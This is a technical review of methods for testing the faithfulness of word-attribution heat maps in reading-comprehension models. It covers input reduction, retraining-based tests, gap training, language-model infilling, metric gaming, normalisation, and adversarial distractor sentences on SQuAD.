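### Questions reduced to a word or two

On SQuAD, a model can keep its answer even when almost nothing is left of the question. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Run the model on the passage and the full question, and note the answer.
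2. Score each word of the question by how much its removal would lower the probability of that answer, using gradient times input as an approximation.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring word and leave the passage as it is.
4. Repeat with new scores for as long as the model selects exactly the same span.

To find the shortest possible question, the researchers explored several removals at each step, choosing from up to five of the lowest-scoring words.

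The model was DrQA, an LSTM reader. Its reduced questions averaged 2.27 words, and its confidence fell only slightly. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers' F1 fell from 80.58 percent with the full question to 31.72 percent with the reduced one. Other workers compared the reduced questions with randomly shortened ones and preferred the reduced version only 53.70 percent of the time.

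Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named the practice sites of both teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first, after which a person could not answer the question. The model's start and end probabilities for the right site stayed near 0.9 through several more removals, and dropped to 0.40 and 0.50 only when the question had been reduced to "did practice Super ?"

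Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to meaningless inputs. They fine-tuned DrQA to spread its probability over many answers when it received a reduced question. The average length of the reduced questions rose to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on them rose to 51.61 percent, with no loss of model accuracy on normal questions.

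Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with pretrained transformers, which earlier research had found to be better at estimating their own uncertainty. The questions became just as short:

| Dataset | Mean question length in tokens | Reduced, BERT | Reduced, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
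| HotpotQA | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

On SQuAD, BERT was more confident with the reduced question than with the full one in 85 percent of cases. But Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence explains the results. The words kept by models trained from different random starting weights overlapped by 57.1 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for randomly shortened questions. Reduced questions also worked for models trained on other datasets, closing on average 46.6 percent of the gap in F1 between randomly shortened questions and full ones. They would not transfer so well if the model's behaviour on them were noise, so they seem to contain cues that models use and people do not recognise.

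This matters for sufficiency, a measure on which a heat map scores well if the model keeps its confidence when only the top words remain. If a heat map marked "did" as the only important word in the Tesla question, and the passage stayed intact, its sufficiency would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, and zero already means no loss of confidence. The score correctly shows that "did" is enough for this model, but the heat map also implies that the model ignored "spend" and "money" when given the full question, and the score is not evidence of that.

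A good score may also be weak evidence for a heat map because many other sets of words would earn one. In Longpre and colleagues' SQuAD experiment, the most common reduced question was the empty string, which made up 40 percent of the total. In those cases the model selected the same span with no question at all, so a test on the question's words could hardly tell a good heat map from a bad one. Neither study deleted words from the passage, because that can remove the answer, so their results don't show how often a few words of the passage would be enough for the model to select the same span.

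Feng and colleagues also found that the heat map can change sharply as words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important. Most deletion tests rank the words only once, on the full text, so by the third or fourth deletion the ranking may no longer describe how the model uses the remaining words.

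### Whether the damaged text misleads the test

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that inputs unlike the training data are a problem but object to the usual reason, that they make the cause of a fall in confidence ambiguous. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause is clear because the output changed when the experimenter replaced some words. Asking what the model would have done if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

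An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference, although they use it to argue for retraining. Each artificial example consists of 16 numbers, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is 1 if z is positive. Only four of the 16 numbers carry information about z, because the vector a is zero in the other 12 places. All 16 share the noise η. The researchers deleted the 12 uninformative numbers first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. The original linear model lost accuracy early, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative numbers started being deleted too.

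Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is wrong. But the formula suggests that the original model did use the 12 numbers. The shared noise can be estimated from them, and a least-squares model gives them weight to subtract this noise from the other four, so deleting them breaks the subtraction. Both tests were therefore correct, because deletion without retraining measured what the original model depended on, while retraining measured where the information lay.

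Hase and colleagues prefer an objection based on what people expect a heat map to reflect, which is what the model learned from its data to treat as evidence. On an unfamiliar input, the model's output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then scores a word's importance as the output for the word minus the output for a lone mask token. The model never saw a lone mask in training, so nothing in the data determined the second output. Another model trained on the same data from a different random start could give different scores. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same argument applies to deletion tests, which may give a heat map a better score for matching these accidents.

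### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues make the damaged inputs familiar by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image. It replaces the top-ranked share with a constant value, trains new models from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the method found information that matters. The researchers trained five models on each of 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings.

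ROAR can underrate a faithful method when a passage repeats information. If a passage gives the opening date twice and the model uses only the first mention, a faithful heat map will mark only that one. When that mention is removed, a retrained model can learn to use the second, and accuracy stays high. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and addressed this problem with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10 percent of the tokens, retrains the model, scores the remaining tokens with the new model, masks another 10 percent, and so on. A faithful method should mark the second mention once the first is masked.

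They summarise the result as a relative area between curves:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

If accuracy averaged over all masking levels is 80 percent for random masking and 60 percent for the method's ranking, and accuracy on a fully masked input is 50 percent, then RACU is (80 − 60)/(80 − 50), or 67 percent. A value of zero or below means the method did no better than random masking.

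Three of the eight datasets were bAbI tasks, which consist of questions about short computer-generated stories. The model chooses its answer from a fixed list, so these are not span-selection tasks like SQuAD. The table gives RACU in percent for RoBERTa-base, with film reviews (IMDB) for comparison.

| Method | bAbI task 1 | bAbI task 2 | bAbI task 3 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64.2 | 57.8 | 34.0 | 25.4 |
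| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 48.1 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.2 | 42.0 | −27.9 | 35.1 |

Integrated gradients was the best method on film reviews and the worst on all three question-answering tasks, though it needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. The figures for task 3 are uncertain, because RoBERTa's own accuracy on that task varied widely between training runs. The reversal still supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against applying results from film reviews to question answering.

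The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one that produced the heat maps. Hooker and colleagues concede this, and Madsen and colleagues write that their test judges an architecture and not a particular trained model. A developer who wants to know why one system answered "1975" learns only how an attribution method tends to perform on systems of that kind. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because the experimenter has to score the whole training set and retrain at every step. Madsen and colleagues consider this infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

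A retrained model can also exploit traces that the deletion leaves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels become a cue. In text, if a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy on bAbI task 3 rise slightly at 60 percent masking, which they attribute to this kind of leak. They argue that leaks can make a method look worse than it is but not better.

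On SQuAD, this problem would probably be severe. If a heat map always ranks the answer first, every altered training passage has a mask where the answer stood, and a retrained span predictor could learn to select that mask. A heat map that was better at finding answers would therefore make the retrained model more accurate, and so would get a worse ROAR score. An experimenter could protect the answer's words from deletion, but the pattern of the other masks might still reveal where the answer is.

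ROAR may also favour blurry heat maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores and advises caution in using them. Neighbouring pixels hold similar information, so deleting a whole patch may lower the retrained model's accuracy more than deleting scattered points, whether or not the original model used that patch. It is unclear whether ROAR has a similar bias on text, towards methods that mark whole phrases.

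### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by training the model once on both complete and shortened inputs. For every training input, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same label. The inputs in a deletion test are then no longer unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on inputs with missing words was up to 22.9 points higher than that of ordinary models.

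They tried this with BERT on BoolQ and MultiRC, deleting words only from the passage. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over several amounts of deletion. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search improves such sets step by step.

| Method | BoolQ, ordinary training | BoolQ, trained with gaps | MultiRC, ordinary training | MultiRC, trained with gaps |
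|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.80 | 12.20 | 15.53 | 11.84 |
| LIME | 52.02 | 36.25 | 39.75 | 28.57 |
| Random search | 55.78 | 31.62 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| Parallel local search | 72.78 | 47.80 | 39.95 | 26.96 |

Every score is lower for the model trained on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues explain that when such texts are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. An explanation can therefore score well on an ordinary deletion test by identifying such a set, even if the model never learned to treat those words as evidence. On BoolQ, the score fell by 24 points for random search and by fewer than 5 for integrated gradients. LIME scored slightly below random search on the ordinary model and slightly above it on the model trained with missing words, although the margins of error overlap.

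The scores may also be lower because the model itself has changed. A model trained with gaps has learned to give the usual answer when most of the passage is missing, so it may depend less on any particular word. The table cannot show how much of the fall comes from this change and how much from removing a distortion.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines similar training with the recursive test. After fine-tuning on masked inputs, the same model can be used for the whole test without retraining. The experimenter masks the highest-scoring tokens, recomputes the scores and repeats until every token is masked. A separate test at each step checks whether the masked text still resembles the training data. The paper also argues that occlusion is valid only for models trained this way. The same reasoning would extend to LIME and SHAP, since their scores also come from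 damaged inputs.

Unlike ROAR, this approach can test the explanation of a single answer using the model that gave the answer, but only if that model was trained with gaps. Testing a gap-trained copy of an ordinary model does not establish that the original's heat maps are faithful. Hase and colleagues accept this and recommend gap training for any model that people intend to explain.

The method would need a further change for SQuAD. A copy that keeps a tenth of the bridge passage will usually lack the answer, "1932", so the original label no longer applies. An experimenter could label such copies unanswerable, as SQuAD 2.0 allows, but the deletion test would then partly measure how readily the model abstains.

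### Filling the gaps with a language model

A third remedy keeps the text fluent by asking a language model to fill each gap. The experimenter can average over the possible fillers:

P(answer) = Σ P(filler | remaining text) · P(answer | text with that filler)

Suppose "opened" is deleted and the language model fills the gap with "opened" with probability 0.6, and with "closed" or "flooded" with probability 0.2 each. If the model under test gives "1932" a probability of 0.90 with "opened" and 0.40 with either of the other words, the average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70. The probability falls by 0.20 instead of 0.30 because the language model often restores the deleted word. If it always restored "opened", the probability would not fall at all, however much the model under test relied on the word.

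Fillers can also add information. If "1930" replaces "1932", the passage is still fluent but supports a different answer. The probability of "1932" then falls partly because of the new date, not only because the old one is missing.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from film reviews and sentence pairs, using BERT and RoBERTa. They treated a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed words. Averaging predictions over replacement words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This may not mean that the altered texts were unfamiliar, since a replacement such as "terrible" in a positive review changes the correct label. Replacing embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using mask tokens. Jantsch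 and colleagues also used zeros in their deletion tests on SQuAD, although with different models.

The recommendation to use mask tokens may not hold for current generative models, which are usually trained without them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) examined two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one tuned to follow instructions in general. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original texts. The table gives the percentage of film reviews that were out-of-distribution after removal of the words that a gradient method had ranked highest. The editors in the table are language models that fill the gaps.

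| How words were replaced | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor, Pythia 2.8B | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Editor, GPT-J | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, almost every text with mask tokens was abnormal, while plain deletion was much less harmful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures for the fine-tuned model as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, so the model may just have become worse at recognising strange text.

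Their test of faithfulness masks the 10 percent of words that an attribution method ranks highest and has the editor replace them to produce the model's second most likely label. If the label does not change, the test masks more words, in steps up to 50 percent. A method does well if few words need to change. On the instruction-tuned model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, whereas the cruder replacements produced conflicting ones. How the experimenter removes words can therefore determine which method appears most faithful. Even with the editors, no method consistently beat random selection on news articles.

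The editor also weakens the test because it tries to produce a particular label and may do so by exploiting a shortcut in the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge this risk and leave question answering to future work. A span predictor has no fixed list of labels, so the editor would need a different target answer, such as "1975", and would have to rewrite the passage to support it.

The recent tests of large language models by Jantsch and colleagues and by Walker and Ewetz still replace words with placeholders. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results are a reason to worry about both tests, although they tested neither zeroed embeddings nor end-of-sequence tokens. Soft deletion erases only part of each word's embedding, but the model was not trained on partly erased embeddings either. Zaman and Belinkov avoid deletion by comparing the heat maps for a sentence and its translation. They tried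 this on judging whether one sentence follows from another, not on question answering.

Removing whole sentences, as ContextCite does, is probably the least disruptive form of deletion for a generative model that nobody can retrain. The remaining text is still grammatical, though an occasional pronoun may have nothing to refer to. But the evidence is coarser, since such a test could not distinguish "opened" from "repainted" in the bridge passage.

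## Deletion scores that change without a better explanation

Even if every shortened passage read as naturally as the original, so that the out-of-distribution objection no longer applied, a deletion score could still change for reasons unrelated to how well a heat map describes the model. Some of these reasons apply to any text, and others are specific to question answering.

### Searching for the highest score

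Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require only a model and a ranking of the words. A developer can therefore calculate the score of a ranking before settling on it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, contrast this with tests of a model's accuracy, which use correct labels that the model cannot see. They built an attribution method that simply searches for the ranking with the best score:

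1. Try each word as the most important one, and calculate comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for that choice.
2. Keep the best partial rankings, up to 100 of them.
3. Extend each one by every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until the rankings include every word.

The search is possible because the total score is a sum with one term for each amount of deletion, and each term depends only on the words ranked so far. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, with RoBERTa as the model, it beat every established method:

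| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step still beat LIME and took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Search also beat LIME on question answering when Hase and colleagues tried a local search on BoolQ.

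Zhou and Shah tested whether their search was subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it, and largely concluded that it was not. They had to remove 25.2 percent of the words to change the model's decision when they used the search's ranking, compared with 28.1 percent when they used LIME's. Random changes to the ranking lowered the search's scores only a little faster than those of other methods. When Zhou and Shah planted cues in the texts, the search found those cues about as well as LIME and SHAP did. They recommend that practitioners use the search directly.

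This is decent evidence for short film reviews, but the first check is close to the original test, since it also deletes words in ranked order. A method can even score best on a deletion test by definition. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion always comes first on a measure that correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word, because occlusion scores are those effects. Its correlation of 1.000 therefore doesn't show whether occlusion is a good method.

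As a remedy, Zhou and Shah suggest testing whether people with an explanation do measurably better at a practical task, such as finding a misleading cue that a model has learned. That result is hard to optimise by search. But an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation marks showed.

### Raising the score by changing the model

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the heat maps alone and altered the model. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone or a text without its highlighted words. For the last two, the network also guesses which answer the model gave to the complete text. The altered model then treats the three kinds of input differently:

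- A complete text goes to the original model, which answers as before.
- If only the highlighted words are present, the original answer gets a probability of 1.
- If the highlighted words are missing, the original answer gets a probability of 0.

On complete texts, the predictions and heat maps barely change, but comprehensiveness rises sharply. The table shows the results for BERT with the top 10 percent of tokens highlighted.

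| Source of the token scores | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, altered | MultiRC, original | MultiRC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Random highlighting on the altered model easily beat LIME on the original one. The model's answer F1 did not change on BoolQ and fell by at most 1.1 points on MultiRC.

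This trick works only if damaged texts are recognisable. On BoolQ, the second network identified the kind of input correctly at least 91.8 percent of the time, but the trick would presumably fail if damaged texts looked natural. Hsia and colleagues also describe an attack without this weakness, on a test called EVAL-X. EVAL-X checks whether a separate evaluator can predict the correct label from the highlighted words alone. The evaluator is trained on randomly masked texts, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

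To get a high score from EVAL-X on film reviews, the researchers highlighted the words that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the model had predicted. With ten such words, the evaluator was right 83.7 percent of the time, and with 100 words it was right 92.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the model's accuracy on full reviews. The highlighting made no use of how the model had reached its prediction. A heat map can therefore score well just by giving away the answer, even on familiar inputs, much as the string-matching program would on SQuAD.

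Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither kind of measure is fit to serve as a benchmark, and they offer no replacement.

### Models with different limits

Two models can also get different scores for equally good heat maps. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that add up the contributions of four inputs. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The correct heat map for each model consists of these numbers.

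Deleting the first model's inputs in order lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second heat map looks more faithful only because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

Their correction rescales the score for each model and each input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

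The limits are the lowest and highest values any ranking could produce. They are 0.50 and 0.75 for the first model, and 0.35 and 0.90 for the second. A raw score of 0.75 therefore becomes 1 for the first model but (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.73 for the second.

Real models differ just as much. On one dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found that normalising scores can change which model appears to have the most faithful explanations. They list eleven studies that compare raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. In that study, models trained on texts with missing words had lower comprehensiveness, and a lower upper limit could explain part of the difference.

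Normalising can change how the attribution methods rank when their scores are averaged over many questions, because it gives more weight to questions where the two limits are close together. The ranking for a single model and question stays the same, because normalising applies the same linear formula to every method.

Finding the exact limits requires comparing every possible order of deletion, and even the ten-word bridge passage has 3,628,800 orders. Edin and colleagues therefore approximated the limits with a search like Zhou and Shah's. On most of their datasets, they kept five partial rankings at each step. For a SQuAD passage of 153 tokens, this would take about 59,000 model runs per limit.

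A correct heat map also does not always reach the upper limit. In another of the paper's examples, the output is 1, of which 0.7 requires both words of one pair and 0.3 requires both words of a second pair. The Shapley values are 0.35 for each word of the first pair and 0.15 for each word of the second. Deleting the words from highest to lowest Shapley value gives an average fall of 0.85. The best possible average is 0.925, but a ranking can reach it only by putting one word from each pair in the top two places, even though both words of the first pair matter equally. The Shapley values get a normalised score of 0.73.

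### What takes the place of a deleted word

An experimenter can delete a word, replace it with a mask or padding token, set its embedding to zero or block attention to it. These choices affect the rest of the text differently. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) reports that deleting a word changes the attention between the remaining words more than replacing it with a token for unknown words does. If the experimenter uses a mask token, a model like BERT may partly restore the removed word, because it was trained to fill masks with suitable words.

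This can reverse the ranking of two heat maps. Suppose, with invented numbers for the bridge question, that the probability of "1932" is 0.90 with the full passage, 0.60 without "opened" and 0.70 without "bridge". A heat map that ranks "opened" first then scores 0.30, and one that ranks "bridge" first scores 0.20. If the model can easily guess a masked "opened" but cannot guess a masked "bridge", the probabilities might instead be 0.80 and 0.70. The first heat map would then score 0.10, below the second's 0.20.

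The choice of replacement for deleted tokens can also favour attribution methods that use the same replacement. In a model that is linear in its embeddings, gradient times input gives exactly the effect of setting an embedding to zero, so a test that replaces tokens with zero vectors should favour it. Lan and colleagues change the attention mask so that no position can attend to a deleted token. This keeps every other word in its place, but it closely resembles AtMan, which calculates its scores by suppressing attention. Replacing deleted tokens with padding has the same effect if the attention mask hides the padding. If it does not, the model has to process a token that it normally ignores.

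The evidence is mixed on how often the way words are removed changes the ranking of attribution methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found conflicting rankings on instruction-tuned Gemma, which suggests that the choice can be decisive. In their study, the damage to the text also varied with the attribution method being tested. Cutting out the top words made 81.4 percent of the texts abnormal when a version of SHAP chose the words, about four times as many as when a gradient method did. In contrast, *SyntaxShap* (2024) reports that the attribution methods kept the same order on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B whether the researchers blocked attention to the unimportant words or replaced them with random ones.

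*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) deals with the problem by averaging the results for deleting words, blocking attention and inserting mask tokens. An average is less sensitive to any one choice, but it hides disagreement between them, since a method that ranks first with one and last with another gets a middling score. Reporting the three results separately would be more informative.

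### Heat maps that keep more of the text

Soft deletion has its own flaw because the attribution scores determine how much of the input it keeps. Under soft sufficiency, a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the amount of text kept can matter more to the score than which words the method picks.

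Method A's scores for the bridge passage add up to 1, so soft sufficiency keeps one of the ten words on average. Method C gives each word the square root of A's score. The ranking is identical, but the scores add up to 1.91, so soft sufficiency keeps almost twice as many words on average. The model will probably find "1932" more easily, which will make C look more faithful than A.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α. They choose α separately for each heat map so that the average score equals a target share π:

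(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. For a target of 0.1, A's scores need no change (α = 1), while C's have to be squared (α = 2), which makes them identical to A's. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews before the correction. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero.

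| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Expected number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words. After the correction, they came last on the same dataset, on both Llama and a Mistral model. Attention and value zeroing, which had been at the bottom, took the top two places on both models. Grad-ELLM came third on one model and fifth on the other.

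The correction may also affect earlier results. *ReAGent* (2024) used uncorrected soft deletion on six generative models and reported that its attribution method was consistently more faithful than common alternatives. In Huang and Chan's corrected comparison, that method's average soft sufficiency was better only than random scores'. However, they ran it with fewer steps to save computation, which could also explain the result.

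The formula fails when many scores are exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Method A gives a positive score to only four of the ten words, so no value of α can keep more than 40 percent of the passage. This matters in practice because most methods in the study beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. An experimenter could add a small constant to every score, but the size of that constant would affect the results.

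On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best corrected average on both models. On one of them, its lead depends on BoolQ, the dataset in the study that is closest to SQuAD. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there, while no method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, its average would be 0.55, slightly behind attention and value zeroing at 0.57. Huang and Chan also tried several layer counts for Grad-ELLM and kept the one that scored best on the same corrected measures for each dataset and model, but they ran most of the other methods with default settings. Choosing a setting by the measures used for evaluation is a mild form of the direct optimisation that Zhou and Shah studied.

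### Answers that the model can no longer select

SQuAD adds a problem that no choice of α can solve. A span predictor cannot select a deleted word, so deleting "1932" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90, the highest possible, whatever the model's reasons for choosing that answer. If only "1932" remains and the model must pick a word from the passage, the probability of "1932" is 1 and sufficiency is −0.10, the best possible.

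A heat map that ranks the answer first therefore scores perfectly on both measures, whether the model uses the whole sentence or always returns the first year. Zhou and Shah's search would find this ranking in its first step.

The effect persists after averaging over several amounts of deletion. On a typical SQuAD passage, deleting tokens in the order such a heat map ranks them removes the whole answer by the second of the five usual levels. The fall is then 0.90 at four of the five levels, so the average fall is at least 0.72, however the heat map ranks the other tokens.

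One possible control is to delete only words outside the answer span. This proposal is based on how the test works, and it would take an experiment to show whether it helps on SQuAD. The protected span should be the model's own answer, so that the test still works when the model is wrong. With this control, methods A and B tie at 0.30. The string-matching program gives each of the other nine words a score of 0, so it has to pick one at random. If only "opened" and "bridge" matter, and deleting them lowers the probability by 0.30 and 0.20 as above, the program's expected score is (0.30 + 0.20) / 9, or about 0.06.

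The control therefore detects a heat map that highlights only the answer, but it cannot distinguish A from B. It also ignores the answer word's score, which is a drawback for generative models. Those models can still write "1932" after the word is deleted from the passage, so deleting it tests whether they copied it.

### Answers stated twice

Suppose the bridge passage continues with "The 1932 opening drew large crowds", and a generative model answers the question. These are invented probabilities for its answer:

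| Words removed from the passage | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Either "1932" | 0.88 |
| Both "1932"s | 0.05 |
| "bridge" | 0.85 |
| "bridge" and the word "opened" | 0.75 |

One heat map might rank the two dates first, while another ranks "bridge" first and "opened" second. After one deletion, the first heat map scores 0.02 and the second 0.05. After two deletions, the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.15. The second heat map would therefore score higher on a test that deletes a single word, even though it misses the answer completely. Zhou and Shah make the same point with a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective may not change the prediction.

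Testing several amounts of deletion reduces the effect but does not remove it. In a version of the four-input example by Edin and colleagues, either word of a pair is enough to produce that pair's share of the output. The best possible average fall is then 0.6, compared with 0.925 when the model needs both words. Even the best heat maps therefore score lower on passages that repeat their evidence, which is a good reason to normalise scores separately for each question.

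Another option is to delete every copy of the answer together and count this as one step. The first heat map would then score 0.85 immediately. Finding the copies is easy when they are identical, but a program that searches for "1932" would miss "the year after 1931". With a span predictor, the experimenter also has to decide whether to measure the probability of "1932" at one position or at any position. Deleting the copy that the model selected reduces the single-position probability to zero, even if the model gives the same answer by selecting the other copy.

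### Answers known without the passage

A language model may have learned the answer in training. This is likely with SQuAD, because its passages come from popular Wikipedia articles. Mixtral, for example, probably did not need the passage to answer that Normandy is in France. The model's memory then acts as another copy of the answer, which deleting words from the passage cannot remove.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied a related problem in models that cite documents. They suspected that a model sometimes answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. To test this, they had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset using retrieved passages. They then took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and inserted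 them without context into other documents.

When the researchers ran the model again, it cited the altered documents for the same phrases in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when the document was relevant but previously uncited. The citations evidently depended in part on matching words. But the passage that actually supported the answer was usually still available, so the model may have answered from it rather than from memory. The study also tested citations, not token attributions.

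A low deletion score can mean either that the heat map missed the important words or that the model barely relied on the passage. If a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.80 without it, the passage adds only 0.15. A heat map whose top words account for 0.12 of this captures most of the passage's effect, yet its comprehensiveness looks poor. If the passage adds nothing, every heat map of its words should score close to zero, and including such questions only makes good and bad methods harder to tell apart.

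The remedy is to ask each question without the passage first. The experimenter can then drop the questions that the model already answers correctly, or divide each score by the probability that the passage adds to the answer. In the example, 0.12 / 0.15 gives 0.80. Division is unreliable when the passage adds very little, because small changes in probability then produce very large scores. Something similar may explain Grad-ELLM's 2.398 on BoolQ, since Huang and Chan divide by the effect of erasing the whole input. Dropping questions avoids this problem, but the remaining questions are about more obscure facts, and the model may use the passage differently when answering them.

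## Realistic edits to questions and passages

An experimenter can avoid damaging the text by changing the facts in it. Suppose the bridge passage becomes "The bridge was designed in 1932 and opened in 1975." This is still ordinary English, but the right answer to "When did the bridge open?" is now "1975". A model will change its answer if it picks the year that goes with "opened", but will still answer "1932" if it picks the first year in the passage.

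The heat map of the original passage can be used to predict how such a change, called a counterfactual edit, will affect the model's answer. We would expect the answer to change if the method gave "opened" a high score, and to stay the same if the score was near zero. The experimenter then runs the model on the edited passage to check the prediction.

### Distracting sentences added to SQuAD

The best-known edits to SQuAD come from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which used them to test models rather than heat maps. Jia and Liang ended each passage with a new sentence that resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong model of the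 time answered "Jeff Dean".

Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. Antonyms replace nouns and adjectives, and words with similar vectors replace names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
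3. Combine the two into a statement using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. Run the model on every surviving version and keep the one that gives the worst answer.

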